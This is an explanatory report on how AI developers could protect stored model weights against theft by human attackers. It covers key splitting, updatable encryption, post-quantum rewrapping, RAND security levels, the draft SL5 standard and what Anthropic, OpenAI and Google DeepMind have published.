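Updatable encryption lets a storage server change the key on an encrypted file without decrypting it. In one design, the file is treated as a series of numbers, and the developer encrypts the i-th number by multiplying it by H(i)^K, where K is the data key and H maps i to an element of a suitable group. To change the key to K′, the developer sends the server a short token, K′ − K. The server then multiplies the i-th encrypted number by H(i)^(K′ − K), which leaves the file encrypted under K′.

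The drawback is that the design needs one exponentiation for every few bytes. If each exponentiation takes 50 microseconds and covers 32 bytes, a thousand processor cores need about six hours for one 14 TB checkpoint and four months for all 500. The design also depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. In addition, a thief who has the old key and steals the token can add the two to get the new key.

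A faster design uses ordinary AES and adds another layer of encryption each time the key changes. After ten changes, a machine has to remove eleven layers to load the model. With either design, the server still has to read and write all 7 PB, which takes the same 19 hours.

Updatable encryption suits a customer whose storage provider must never see the decrypted files. A developer with trusted machines next to its storage can decrypt and re-encrypt the files on those machines, which is simpler and leaves only one layer of encryption.

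### What a new key cannot undo

None of these operations helps against someone who already has an old file and either its data key or both its wrapped data key and the old wrapping key.

Frequent replacement also does little against a fast attack. Chainflip changed its whole key every three days, but the thief took the first coins less than 20 hours after connecting to the validators. An attack of that length started at a random time would finish before the next key change about 73% of the time. Daily changes would lower this to about 18%, but a thief who could start just after a change would still succeed.

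Chainflip could have changed keys more often. According to its published timeline, the emergency replacement took seven minutes once the order had gone through, but by then the thief had taken most of the coins. For a wrapping key, an early alarm is more useful than a shorter interval between refreshes, because refreshing the shares doesn't help once a thief has t of them and can rebuild the key.

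### Moving stored weights to post-quantum wrapping

A thief can also copy an encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped data key and wait for a way to break the wrapping. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA says adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available".

AES-256, the cipher that encrypts the checkpoint, is in little danger of being broken. A quantum computer would need about 2^128 steps to search for a key, which is still out of reach. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an Anthropic model in July improved the best attack on a version of AES-128 shortened from ten rounds to seven. AES-256 has fourteen rounds, and the attack needs 2^105 chosen messages, whereas a 14 TB checkpoint has fewer than 2^40 blocks.

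The weak point is a data key that is wrapped with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, including threshold ElGamal on a curve, or that a broker sends over a connection protected only by those methods.

How much this matters depends on how long the weights must stay secret. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the security researcher Steven Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, but most people do not. Model weights probably lose much of their value within a few years as better models appear. For a checkpoint from 2026, a quantum computer in 2045 is therefore a minor threat, but an attack on elliptic curves that becomes practical in 2027 is a serious one.

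There is some public evidence of such an attack, but no confirmation. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on the curve P-256. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, notes that Google did not explain why it singled out that curve. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, relays Bruce Schneier's report that a reliable source described P-256 as broken in the cryptographers' sense, which does not necessarily mean that an attack is practical.

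Opinions differ on whether RSA is affected. The NSA still accepts RSA, and Bellovin infers from this that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers. According to Soghoian, Cloudflare's chief executive, who said the company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too. A developer that rewraps its data keys under RSA may therefore have to rewrap them again soon.

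For stored weights, the move can begin with the cheapest steps.

1. Wrap the data keys of all new checkpoints with a post-quantum or symmetric method.
2. Rewrap the 500 existing data keys and delete the old wrapped copies, including those in backups.
3. Re-encrypt the most valuable checkpoints under new data keys, in case someone has copied the old wrapped keys but not yet the files.
4. Replace the signatures on checkpoints, policies and approvals.

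Signatures can be migrated last because breaking one later does not reveal anything encrypted earlier, although someone who can forge a signature at the time of a request may be able to obtain a key. A US executive order of June 2026 follows the same sequence, with deadlines for the most important federal systems of 2030 for key establishment and 2031 for signatures. The deadline for the remaining systems is 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their migrations forward to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

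### What the lattice results change

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices. ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for delivering keys, is based on these lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the algorithm does not break ML-KEM.

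An ML-KEM key consists of several blocks of 256 numbers. The new attack's advantage over earlier ones appears as the blocks get longer, but ML-KEM reaches higher security levels by adding more blocks of the same length. At that length, the new attack is far slower than the earlier ones. The group estimates that breaking the smallest version this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. It expects someone to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether it will ever be faster than the older attacks at the sizes in use.

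Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on lattices without this structure, and other results in its papers strengthen the case for them. Systems built on these lattices are less efficient, which matters for millions of web connections but hardly at all for 500 wrapped keys. They would suit stored weights well once a standard exists, and the review group urges NIST to standardise more varied designs.

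On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their migration, starting with critical systems. Soghoian notes that NIST named no algorithms and does not appear to have addressed the separate, unpublished findings about older cryptography. NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods. CyberScoop reported that the earlier plan was to formally deprecate RSA by 2030.

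A custodian of weights therefore has the same goal but less time to reach it. The review group recommends the highest security level an application can support. For stored weights, this needs little storage, because a data key wrapped with ML-KEM-1024, the largest version, takes up about 1.6 kB, or 0.8 MB for all 500. The group also encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker must break both. According to Valsorda, the NSA now accepts a common hybrid that it previously advised against.

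A hybrid can also work around the difficulty of dividing an ML-KEM key among several holders. The developer masks each data key twice, once with threshold ElGamal and once with an ML-KEM key that stays whole in an HSM. To recover the data key, an attacker needs the HSM's key and either t shares or the ability to compute discrete logarithms. A developer that needs no public wrapping key can instead wrap with AES alone, and then needs post-quantum methods only for its connections and signatures.

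The review group also advises building systems in which a broken scheme can be replaced quickly. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes this as replacing algorithms while preserving security and ongoing operations. For checkpoints, this means each file's header records the wrapping method and key version, so that old and new files can coexist during a change. The header needs a signature, and loading software needs a list of methods it no longer accepts. Otherwise an attacker could plant a false checkpoint whose header specifies the broken method.

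## What do AI developers and their security standards do today?

Leading AI developers have said publicly that they encrypt their model weights and require more than one person to approve access. None appears to have announced splitting a key. The security standards written for model weights don't require key splitting either, although one lists it as an option.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on weight theft introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level adds measures to those of the levels below. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks for security teams, not as a certification standard.

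| Level | Attackers | Encryption and keys | Approval by several people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | "At least 128-bit encryption" | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically | 256-bit encryption; "All keys are secured in a key management system" | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Keys on machines that run nothing less secure | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights |
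| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | A key "generated within the TEE and stored only within the TEE" (a trusted execution environment) | No one or two people can reach the machines without further approval |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The weights stay on an isolated network or inside an HSM-like device, and nobody can recover a lost key | Nobody works with the system alone |

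RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) comes closest to requiring a quorum to release a key. It also requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass this approval, for instance by opening files directly. A split key would enforce a similar rule for stored weights, because anyone who opened the files would find only ciphertext.

SL4 fits less well with a split key. If a key never leaves one machine's trusted execution environment, brokers cannot hold shares of it, and no other machine can decrypt the weights file. The developer still has to load the weights onto that machine, and a quorum could control that step.

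SL5 bars any alternative way to retrieve a key: "If the password or security key is lost, those data are lost forever." That seems to rule out a second wrapping key for recovery. It probably allows the spare shares in a 3-of-5 key, since combining any three shares is the ordinary way to access the key. The details of SL5 are less settled than those of the lower levels. For the device's casing, RAND cites "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, but that standard has only four levels.

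In April 2024, the NSA and its partners gave simpler advice to organisations that deploy AI, telling them to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in an HSM. This matches the quorum design at most, since an HSM can hold a whole key.

### The SL5 Standard

RAND concluded that no company could yet reach Security Level 5 (SL5). A task force of security specialists, including people from Anthropic and OpenAI, is now trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The project's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, warns in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

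The task force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), adapts 43 controls, most of them from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. It puts machines that work directly with the weights in "Weight Enclaves", separate zones within a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single building, and its hardware limits how much data can leave. Links between buildings pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

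The draft applies SP 800-53's dual authorization to operations on the most capable models and on the keys that protect them. At least one approver must come from the most thoroughly vetted of five staff tiers. Developers can enforce the rule "through cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows". They can therefore comply either by splitting the key or by using approval software that leaves it whole.

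The draft has no separate entry for SC-12, the NIST control on establishing and managing keys. Thiergart and colleagues call it a partial overlay, limited to measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips. A developer can set up a split key much faster than a secure building, so the omission does not imply that key custody is unimportant.

Two unresolved questions affect keys. The first is whether developers can rely on encryption devices certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or need the NSA's Type 1 equipment, which only the government and its contractors can get. The second is whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in series.

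Any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the bandwidth limit must use encrypted physical media. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" but does not specify who should hold the data key. A developer could send the disk by courier and have a quorum release the key only after the receiving machine passes attestation.

### What developers have published

Anthropic wrote in *Frontier Model Security* that it "is implementing two-party controls". In May 2025, it introduced a stricter tier of protection called ASL-3, and *Activating ASL3 Protections* listed "two-party authorization for model weight access" among more than 100 controls. In July 2026, Anthropic said that "models are protected by two-party controls", along with checks on each user and multifactor authentication.

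OpenAI's most recent account of its encryption, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers unreleased models and lists "encryption (at rest and in transit)" and "multi-party approval". In 2024, OpenAI proposed that future hardware keep weights encrypted until they are loaded, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*.

Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes OpenAI's 2024 rule for unreleased weights as multi-party approval for "access grants". According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, employees need approval when they request certain roles. An employee who has such a role may then be able to use it alone until it expires. Requiring a quorum to approve each release of a data key would be stricter, but too slow for routine restarts.

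Google DeepMind sets its targets by security level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, reports a new "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's SL2. The previous version reserved Security Level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. If Google follows RAND's lists, it would keep keys in a key management system at Security Level 2+ and confine them to a trusted execution environment at Security Level 4.

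METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds weight security to be a common element of twelve developers' policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. But on several points that matter for key custody, nothing appears to be public from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind:

- whether any wrapping key is split, and with what threshold
- who can release a data key, and whether any of them work outside the company
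- whether one administrator can change the approval rule
- whether backups and retired models have separate keys

The lack of public references to key splitting is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because RAND advises companies at SL4 to treat details of their weight security as sensitive. But "two-party authorization" does not necessarily mean a 2-of-n key. It can also mean a quorum that only software enforces.

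Developers do not claim that two-party approval stops every conspiracy. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes a version of Anthropic's policy that puts "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3. The post also argues that an AI company's weights are no more secure than its computing providers.

### Where else could the effort go?

A security team that builds a threshold system has less time for other measures, some of which protect against attacks that a split key cannot stop.

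| Measure | Stolen backup | Intruder on a machine running the model | One corrupt administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split key | The thief can't read it | No protection | Can't decrypt stored copies alone |
| Fewer copies | There are fewer to steal | There are fewer machines to attack | Fewer people have access |
| Bandwidth limit | No protection | Copying the weights can take years | Can still carry out a disk |
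| Confidential computing | Helps if only attested machines can get the key | Can't read protected memory without a flaw or physical attack | Same as for an intruder |
| Insider programme | Little protection | Little protection | Colleagues are more likely to notice |

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, one of these measures, was the next step for protecting weights, although they considered it immature in 2024. They disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a large cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 20 people to copy the weights.

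Insider-threat programmes rely partly on colleagues noticing warning signs. RAND cites a US defence study of employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. A split key gives colleagues time to notice such signs, because a corrupt employee has to recruit others before opening a stored file.

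The experts disagreed most sharply about bandwidth limits. Some called them incredibly useful, and others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting outbound data to about 5% of the weights' size per year. For the 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, so a full copy would take 20 years. But RAND warns that models still perform decently with only four bits per weight. A thief could shrink this model to 500 GB and copy it in five years.

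No practical bandwidth limit protects a key. One of RAND's SL3 examples allows a server to send out 400 KB an hour, which is enough to send a 32-byte data key in about a third of a second. Splitting the wrapping key would not stop an intruder from taking the data key from a running machine, sending it out within the limit and using it to decrypt a backup stolen elsewhere.

A developer can close this gap by encrypting the off-site backup under a different data key, which only a human quorum can release. The key from the running machine would then open only the copy behind the bandwidth limit. This requires encrypting the file once more and wrapping 32 more bytes.

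### Is a split key worth having if weights are usually decrypted?

A sceptic can point out that the most valuable model is the one in use. Its weights may be in the memory of a thousand machines all day, and an intruder on those machines has no reason to attack the key holders. RAND similarly notes that extra security against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. On this view, a team should first harden the machines that run the model, and an ordinary HSM is good enough for the wrapping key.

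RAND counts two known weight leaks, involving models from Meta and Mistral. A split key would not have prevented either leak, because in both cases the developer had already given outsiders a usable copy.

But most files are not in use. Of the 500 checkpoints in the earlier example, perhaps two or three are loaded at any time, and the rest exist only as encrypted files. A retired model may have no running copy at all, so whoever controls the key controls all access to it. Backups and disks in transit are also outside the machines the sceptic wants to harden first.

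How much that is worth depends on what is in the archive. A thief would usually prefer the newest model to an older one, but a model retired because it was dangerous could remain attractive for years. A recent training checkpoint may be almost as good as the released model, and it includes the optimizer's state.

Splitting the archive's key also takes little extra work. The sceptic's objection is stronger against a threshold system for everyday loading, because that system must run day and night.

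### Commitments that outsiders could check

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says its framework covers how it protects model weights. The company has also proposed a federal law that would prohibit companies from lying about complying with their own frameworks but leave technical methods flexible. Such laws make companies' promises public but don't require any particular form of key custody.

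The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further, with a commitment to "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" (quoted in METR, 2025), which the code defines as going beyond best practice. OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy both regimes, but the phrase "multi-party approval" would be accurate whether two people approved every decryption or approved a role once a year.

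A more useful requirement would make each company state which operations need a quorum, how many approvers each operation needs, what kinds of people the approvers are, and who can change the rule. IANA publishes this information for the DNS root key. A company that considers the information too sensitive to publish could give it to an outside auditor and publish only the auditor's findings.

The auditor could then use an unimportant checkpoint to test that a group one approver short of the threshold can't open it, and that an administrator acting alone can't lower the threshold. The auditor should also compare the HSM's or brokers' own log of released data keys with the signed approvals, since a release without a matching approval or standing policy would show that the quorum can be bypassed.
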